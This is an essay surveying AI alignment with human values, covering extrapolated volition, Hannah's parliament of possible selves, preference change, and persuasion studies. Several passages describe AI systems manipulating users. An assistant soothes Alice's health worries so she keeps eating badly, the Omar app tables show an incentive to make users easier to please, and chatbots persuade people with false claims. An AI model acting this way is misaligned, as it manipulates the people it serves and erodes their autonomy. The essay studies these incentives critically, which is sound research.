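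The comparison leaves out an important part of an experiment, looking at the result. Arbital admits that the Greeks might have looked at the machine's plans before letting it act, been horrified by the lack of glorious deaths, and put their old values back. If they didn't look, they might have missed a fatal error in the program. Arbital suggests that one person could see the plans and answer only yes or no. Dewey would probably want people to live with a small part of the result before deciding on the rest, since people are poor at predicting even how eating yoghurt for a week will change their tastes. A superintelligent machine might predict such changes much better, but the people inspecting its plans would still be poor at it.

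### A guide or a definition?

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky came to think that his essay had confused a good world for people to live in with an "initial dynamic", a process that would run at the start and produce the machine's goals. This process does not have to define value. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), whose paper also appeared as a post by crazy88 and a co-author, give this as their main reason for thinking the proposal might survive objections to ideal advisers. A method of finding out what people value only has to be accurate enough to produce a good outcome, whereas a philosopher's definition has to be right in every case.

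This defence is harder for Yudkowsky to use than for others, because Arbital pairs his design with a theory of what "right" means. On that theory, a person who asks what is right is asking what they would want if they were fully informed, had heard every argument, and understood and controlled themselves perfectly. If so, extrapolation is more than a guide, and a case where it gives a bad answer counts against the theory. Someone who rejects the theory can still use the method as a guide, but must then say what it is a guide to, just as Enoch's watch can be nearly right only because there is a correct time.

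Arbital calls the design far too difficult for a first attempt at building a machine more intelligent than people. The machine would act on its own across an unlimited range of matters, and phrases like "know more" already seem to involve value judgements. Arbital recommends giving the first system a limited task and leaving extrapolation for a later one.

### A parliament of selves

Before a machine can combine everyone's extrapolated wishes, it may need to work out each person's. crazy88 and a co-author argue that in that case Sobel's objections to a single ideal adviser apply. They suggest a parliament instead, adapting an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different ages and developing in different ways. Some of these versions would sit in the parliament, where they would vote and trade with one another.

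Suppose Hannah's parliament has 60 farmers and 40 musicians. It has to decide whether she should live in the valley or the city, and whether she should keep or sell her violin. If every member has one vote on each question, the farmers win both. Now suppose each member instead has ten votes to divide between the two questions. The farmers care mostly about the valley and the musicians mostly about the violin.

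| | For the valley | For the city | For selling the violin | For keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 farmers | 9 votes each | 0 | 1 vote each | 0 |
| 40 musicians | 0 | 2 votes each | 0 | 8 votes each |
| Total | 540 | 80 | 60 | 320 |

Hannah moves to the valley and keeps her violin, which seems better for her than letting the farmers win everything. The parliament also gives her conflicting selves a way to reach a decision, and no single adviser has to live every life and have her memory wiped in between.

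crazy88 and the co-author admit that the proposal has other weaknesses. No member has lived every possible life, so each may misjudge the lives they haven't lived. If most of the possible lives would drive Hannah mad, members chosen at random could produce "a vote by the mad". Accurate simulations might also be people, in which case the designers would have duties to them. And the members, like Sobel's single adviser, might think the real Hannah so limited that she would be better off dead.

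Yudkowsky thought the parliament was the best model anyone had offered for combining a person's different possible wishes, but he disagreed about how an adviser should use experience. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, and he didn't want an AI system to count this as a reason to give him some. He wanted the adviser to judge possible lives by his present concern for his future self, without taking on each future self's cravings. This works well for heroin, but it is less helpful to the student who is learning to like classical music, since she hopes to outgrow her present concerns.

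In response to the worry about being better off dead, he said that people feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so an adviser used to a superhuman life might see an ordinary one as a terrible loss. He thought any method of extrapolation would have to remove this distortion anyway, because it makes people's preferences inconsistent. But there are many ways to make preferences consistent, and some could still rank an ordinary life below death.

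A more serious flaw came to light later. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing it. In Bostrom's original version, members bargain in the knowledge that, if they fail to agree, one of them will become dictator at random. Suppose 1% of members really want everyone else to suffer, that the hell they would create is worth −100 to each of the others, and that the best possible world is worth +1. Then, even if every other dictator would create the best possible world, failing to agree is worth

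0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to an ordinary member. She would do better to accept a deal worth nothing to her, so the 1% could demand nearly everything in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator as a starting point. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to build the machine. A parliament within one person could face the same trouble if a few of her possible selves hated the rest.

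### The case against starting from preferences

Most technical research has aimed at something much simpler. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers about aligning AI systems with human values. They found that 79% did not define or describe values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. They also report that 53% treated values as fixed, but this figure is weak evidence because two readers of the same paper agreed on the question only 51% of the time. They drew their sample from work up to 2024 that cited four well-known papers. At least three of those four were about training systems on human feedback, so the sample probably makes preferences look more dominant than they are in the field as a whole.

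Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences should not be the starting point, because people construct them from their values and reasons. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she may end up very poor, and moving to a country with secure jobs but no political freedom. She may find neither option better. They need not be equal in value either, because a slightly higher salary abroad would not make moving better. If an AI system represents her values with a single number for each option, it will recommend one of them, even though she has not yet formed a preference.

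Expected utility theory describes how people should pursue their preferences, but it gives almost no guidance on what they should want for its own sake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that correcting people's beliefs, or working out what they would want after more thought, solves part of the problem. But they don't think it covers cases in which someone's values change, for instance because she takes up a new way of life or adapts to an oppressive one. More information may not show whether her old or her new values should guide the AI system.

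Much of this resembles John Dewey's account of how people form ends while deciding what to do, but the resemblance doesn't show that he influenced it. The Dewey whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite on learning what to maximise is Daniel Dewey, who wrote about AI in 2011. They also cite Elizabeth Anderson, but for her own work on values that people can't always measure on one scale.

They propose instead to align a system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. They think existing training already does something like this. People who rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness or harmlessness are judging how well it does a job, and may not want the answers themselves. On this view, a good assistant admits that it is unsure what a person values and doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. If Hannah asked one whether to farm or tour,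 it would tell her about the lambing season and the orchestra's finances, perhaps suggest trying each for a month, and leave the decision to her.

This is closer to Dewey's method than a parliament is, because Hannah does her own reflecting and can try things out. But a good assistant is also supposed to let her values grow in acceptable ways without manipulating her, and someone has to decide what is acceptable. Negotiation spreads that decision among many people but doesn't guarantee that they decide well, since planters could once have negotiated standards for a good overseer.

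### When is a new value an improvement?

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that theories of corrected preferences always rely on standards from elsewhere, because a ranking of options doesn't show what counts as "full information" or which influences a person should discount. Philosophers ran into the same problem when they tried to choose between ways of informing an ideal adviser.

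Edelman and colleagues also criticise developers who write down principles in ordinary language and rely on a chatbot to interpret them. Suppose a developer instructs a system to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help him pass, while refusing might help him learn. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which matters more, and adding more principles may have unforeseen effects. This is a fair criticism of very short lists, but a longer document can explain how its principles fit together and what they are for. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their alternative, a more structured way of representing values, is still mostly theoretical.

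They do suggest how to recognise an improvement without first agreeing on what is good. A new value may correct an error or omission in an old one, or explain when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to think that both matter as ways of respecting the person she is talking to, and so work out when to be blunt. This is like Richardson's account of how people make vague ends more specific, and it faces a similar objection, since a man could also reconcile honesty and tact by deciding that both are ways of getting people to like him.

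Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues tried to find improvements in people's values by asking them. A chatbot interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they said they would pay attention to whether she could talk to older people she trusted, or connect the choice with her own faith. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a map of which values people thought wisest.

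Eighty-nine percent of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. This is impressive for such a divisive subject, but people can think a process is fair and still doubt that it made anyone wiser. The participants were also judging advice meant for someone else, and Dewey would have wanted to hear from girls who had followed it.

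## What should an AI system do when it can change what people want?

The chatbot that interviewed these Americans may have changed their values as well as recorded them. Any AI system that people deal with regularly can affect what they want. If developers have trained it to satisfy people, it can succeed either by giving them what they want or by leading them to want something easier to provide.

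Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with a woman called Alice. She has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it will go against one of her two requests.

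Suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's satisfaction over the long run. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her worries, and she goes on eating badly and is quite content. She might have been horrified by this outcome beforehand, but she no longer objects to it.

### A model of people who change

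Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. The system takes an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new situation, and its aim is to collect as much reward as possible in total. A fixed reward function determines how good each step is. Carroll and colleagues let this function change, so their model has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world
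- *Θ*, the person's possible states of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- *A*, the actions open to the system
- *T*, the probability that an action will lead from one state of the world and of mind to another
- *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>, a separate reward function for each state of mind *θ*

In this model, a system influences a person if her states of mind develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. Good teachers influence their pupils in this sense, so influence is not bad in itself.

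If one course of action is best by every reward function, the system should take it. Often there isn't one, and the designer has to choose which of the person's judgements to use. The designer could add up the rewards as the person would judge them at the start (*R*<sub>*θ*0</sub>), as she would judge them at the end (*R*<sub>*θH*</sub>), or as she judges each moment when it comes (*R*<sub>*θt*</sub>).

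Here is an invented example in which these disagree. An app can offer Omar either piano lessons or funny clips in the evenings, and has to stick to one. Omar wants to learn the piano, so he values an evening of lessons at 6 and an evening of clips at 1. But after a single evening of clips, he permanently values clips at 9 and lessons at 0. Lessons don't change his preferences.

| Who judges | Lessons, two evenings | Clips, two evenings | Lessons, three evenings | Clips, three evenings |
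|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar at the start | 12 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Omar each evening | 12 | 10 | 18 | 19 |
| Omar at the end | 12 | 18 | 18 | 27 |

Lessons win easily by the standards Omar had when he downloaded the app, but clips win by the standards he ends up with, because by then he thinks well even of the first evening. If he judges each evening at the time, lessons win over two evenings but clips win over three, because clips score 5 points lower than lessons on the first evening and 3 points higher on each later one.

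Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can move from one state of mind to another but not back. If the changed person would be more satisfied on average than the original could ever be, a system that adds up satisfaction moment by moment will have an incentive to change him, provided it plans far enough ahead.

Suppose the labels were swapped, so that Omar starts out valuing clips at 6 and lessons at 1, and one evening of lessons leaves him valuing lessons at 9 and clips at 0. The numbers in the table are the same, but most people would now be glad that the app had changed him. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, a different story can make the same influence seem desirable. Their model therefore can't be used to distinguish learning from moulding unless somebody supplies that judgement.

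### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give a system, including the three above.

| Objective | What the system aims for | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Satisfaction at each moment, as judged then | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Whatever the last self approves of | Ignores the objections of earlier selves |
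| Initial | Whatever the first self approves of | Can lock in the first preferences |
| Natural shifts | What the person would have come to approve of without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve further |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time satisfaction, without altering how the person develops | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic | Satisfaction at the next step only | Misses harm that comes later |
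| Privileged | Whatever one "correct" self approves of | Somebody has to pick that self |
| ParetoUD | What every possible self likes at least as much as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of a privileged objective. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to the real-time objective, since a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard chatbot training is closer to the final objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, and by then it may have flattered or misled them.

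A system that serves the initial self has no incentive to make people easier to please, but it can keep them from changing their preferences later. If it learns the preferences of a man called Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to draw him back if he loses interest. Serving people's initial preferences can also cause them to lose those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. The system encourages him until he becomes one, and then keeps him writing poetry after he has come to hate it.

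Planning only one step ahead rules out slow manipulation but not clickbait, because a misleading headline gets a click immediately and the reader loses trust only later. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a course of action only if every self the person could become likes it at least as much as having no system. Among the actions that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Suppose both Omars value an evening without the app at 3. Clips fail because the original Omar values them at 1, and lessons fail because the changed Omar values them at 0, so the app must do nothing. This seems too cautious, since the Omar who objects to lessons will never exist unless the app creates him.

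Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they considered either encourages bad influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are simple and show only that these failures can happen, not how often they do. The authors also assume that the system knows every state of mind a person could reach and what would lead to it, which no real system does. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because even a system with this knowledge would have no obvious right answer. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count.

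### When is influence acceptable?

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) called for a new field, "Preference Science", to study how AI systems change what people want. They distinguished permissible changes from manipulation, and stressed that people have preferences about how their own preferences should change. Together with Zhi-Xuan and Carroll, Franklin and Ashton later argued that a broad AI assistant can't aim at a person's changing preferences, so they favour the standards of a good assistant instead. Franklin also worked with Edelman and colleagues, who want a way of representing values that separates changes people would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation.

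In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on Dewey's idea that people form provisional ends-in-view while they act. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, and argue that developers should govern how a system affects all four over time. They want people's values to remain coherent, grounded in evidence, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation, and they want any changes to those values to leave people more capable of acting for themselves. These criteria are sensible, but most of the difficulty in applying them is deciding what counts as manipulation or as proper reflection.

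A designer might start by limiting how a system can influence people, allowing it to give them true information and good reasons but not to deceive or threaten them. However, such a system could still make a man too frightened to visit his daughter abroad by telling him nothing but true stories about plane crashes. The designer could also require balance, but would then have to decide which facts matter and how vividly to present them, a problem Brandt also faced with his cognitive psychotherapy.

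Judging influence by its outcome would rule out the plane crash stories, because the man ends up worse off. But it would allow a system to cure him of smoking by inventing a message from his doctor about a shadow on his lung. Judging by outcome also requires a standard of what is better for him, and people disagree about that in the harder cases.

The system could instead ask people's permission beforehand. The smoker could then refuse to let the system lie to him. But the would-be poet would have agreed to become a poet. Asking can also block changes for the better. For example, a boy whose parents taught him to despise the family next door may not want to start liking them.

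People's approval after their desires change is even less reliable, because the system can cause that approval. Bob may thank the system for showing him something he had missed, and Alice is happy with her assistant.

Requiring a person's approval both before and after a change to their desires would protect Bob and the poet. But a landlord who is tired of feeling sorry for his tenants could ask a system to make him stop, and be delighted with the result. He would have approved both times, but Dewey would want the tenants' views considered too.

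Designers can combine these tests. A system could tell people how it is likely to change them, ask for their agreement, make the changes gradually and keep them easy to reverse. The app could ask Omar whether he wants clips in the evenings, then ask again after he has gone a week without them. This would not settle every case, but it would prevent the app from changing Omar merely because he would then be easier to please.

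### Helping people reflect before learning from them

Kanwal and Tran also stress that asking people about their preferences helps form them. In a well-known experiment, people favoured a medical treatment when told how many patients survived it rather than how many died, although the probabilities were the same. If questions shape the answers anyway, a system might do better to help people think before it learns from their answers.

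Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried this with 21 people at the University of Waterloo. The participants watched a blue figure pick apples on a small grid shared with three grey figures, each with its own orchard. They had to explain to a chatbot what it would mean for the blue figure to behave respectfully.

The chatbot showed each person a few contrasting examples and asked whether the behaviour was respectful and why. It then guessed what the person was looking for and suggested other things to consider. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the research, gives a sample message in which the chatbot guesses that the person cares whether the figure stays in its own orchard, and suggests also considering whether it picks up litter or steals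 apples. The person could adopt or reject these ideas.

After the conversation, participants labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers used 20 of them to test how well the system predicted each person's labels. They compared this system with a version that was given the person's explanations of the examples but not the reflective part of the conversation. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Random guessing would score about 50% in both studies.

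| | With reflection | Without reflection | Standard model trained on 30 of the person's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour (21 people) | 68% | 59% | 59% |
| Self-driving car (9 people) | 65% | 53% | 79% |

Reflection helped in both studies, although the second was very small and an ordinary model with more examples did better there. The system needed only four to six examples from each person, which helps when people don't have time to label thirty.

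But these results don't show that reflection improved anyone's values. After hearing the chatbot's suggestions, participants could explain the first examples again, but only 7 of the 21 and 1 of the 9 did. Much of the gain may have come from people telling the system more about what they already thought. Blair and colleagues report that the method worked even for people whose opinions didn't change.

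Where people changed their minds, the comparison favours the reflective system, because participants labelled the scenarios after talking to it. Suppose a man had never thought about litter until the chatbot mentioned it, and he then labelled the scenarios with litter in mind. The reflective system can predict his labels because it suggested the standard he used, while the other version has no information about it. In interviews, five participants in the first study said the chatbot's suggestions made them reconsider their definitions. The accuracy score doesn't show whether they had learned something about respect or had just gone along with the chatbot.

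### Asking who became wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked people about improvement directly. Their study began with a chatbot interviewing Americans. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing, and cares about for more than practical reasons. If a woman is picking a restaurant to meet an old friend, she cares whether it is open only for practical reasons, but her wish for somewhere they can talk intimately reflects a value.

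The researchers count a new value as wiser than an old one in a given situation if a person who has learned to choose by the new one no longer needs the old. Their interviews with 500 people produced 85 distinct values. GPT-4 then wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and each participant judged three of the stories. If most people agreed that the person in a story had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting map, which they call a moral graph, has 100 arrows.

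The researchers used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values. It gives more weight to arrows from values that rank highly themselves, rather than just counting the arrows that point to a value. In the question about abortion, one value from women who had considered an abortion rose towards the top as more participants joined. It slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes instead. Mill might have welcomed this, since the method gave weight to experienced judges without anyone having to choose them in advance. But this is one example, and the women's experience doesn't by itself show that their value was wiser.

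The arrows record agreement among people who all read stories by the same AI model, and the researchers had designed the model's instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The agreement would be better evidence of improvement if people had reached it independently. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases. They could check for this by having the model write the opposite story for each pair, in which someone moves from the supposedly wiser value to the other, and showing it to different people. If those people approved of that change too, the arrows would mainly be evidence that GPT-4's stories are persuasive.

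A study of whether values improve would need to follow people who had adopted a new value and find out how it affected them and others. This would take much longer than the 15 minutes the typical participant spent on the moral graph.

### When does guided reflection become persuasion?

A chatbot can change people's opinions in one short conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes.

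The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further still.

The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

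Participants could hardly tell false claims from true ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to participants feeling they had learned a lot.

This is a problem for any test that relies on approval afterwards, because people may sincerely report that a conversation taught them something when it misled them. It also complicates the test that looks at process, because the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information, which is how a good adviser would help somebody reflect. An observer would have to check whether the claims were true and what they left out.

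These experiments dealt mostly with opinions about policy, not desires. The last one came closer to testing desires, because participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to an AI system gave about 15 pence more on average than people who had talked to professional canvassers. But when the researchers offered participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they found no lasting effect from either kind of conversation.

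The changes of opinion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation therefore seems to have little lasting effect. The experiments don't show whether small effects would add up for someone who talks to the same assistant every day.

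Blair and colleagues' chatbot was not instructed to persuade anyone or trained to get its suggestions accepted. But a company could easily reward a similar chatbot for accurately predicting people's judgements. People with simple standards are easier to predict, so the chatbot could raise its score by suggesting simple standards. A woman who began with seven ideas about respect might end up with one, and be pleased with how clear her thinking had become.

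To test whether chatbots change people's values, researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots that make different suggestions, then ask about their values again several months later. If people's values still depended on which chatbot they got, the chatbots would have done more than help them work out what they already cared about. Some of the suggestions might have been good, but the researchers would need other evidence to find out which.
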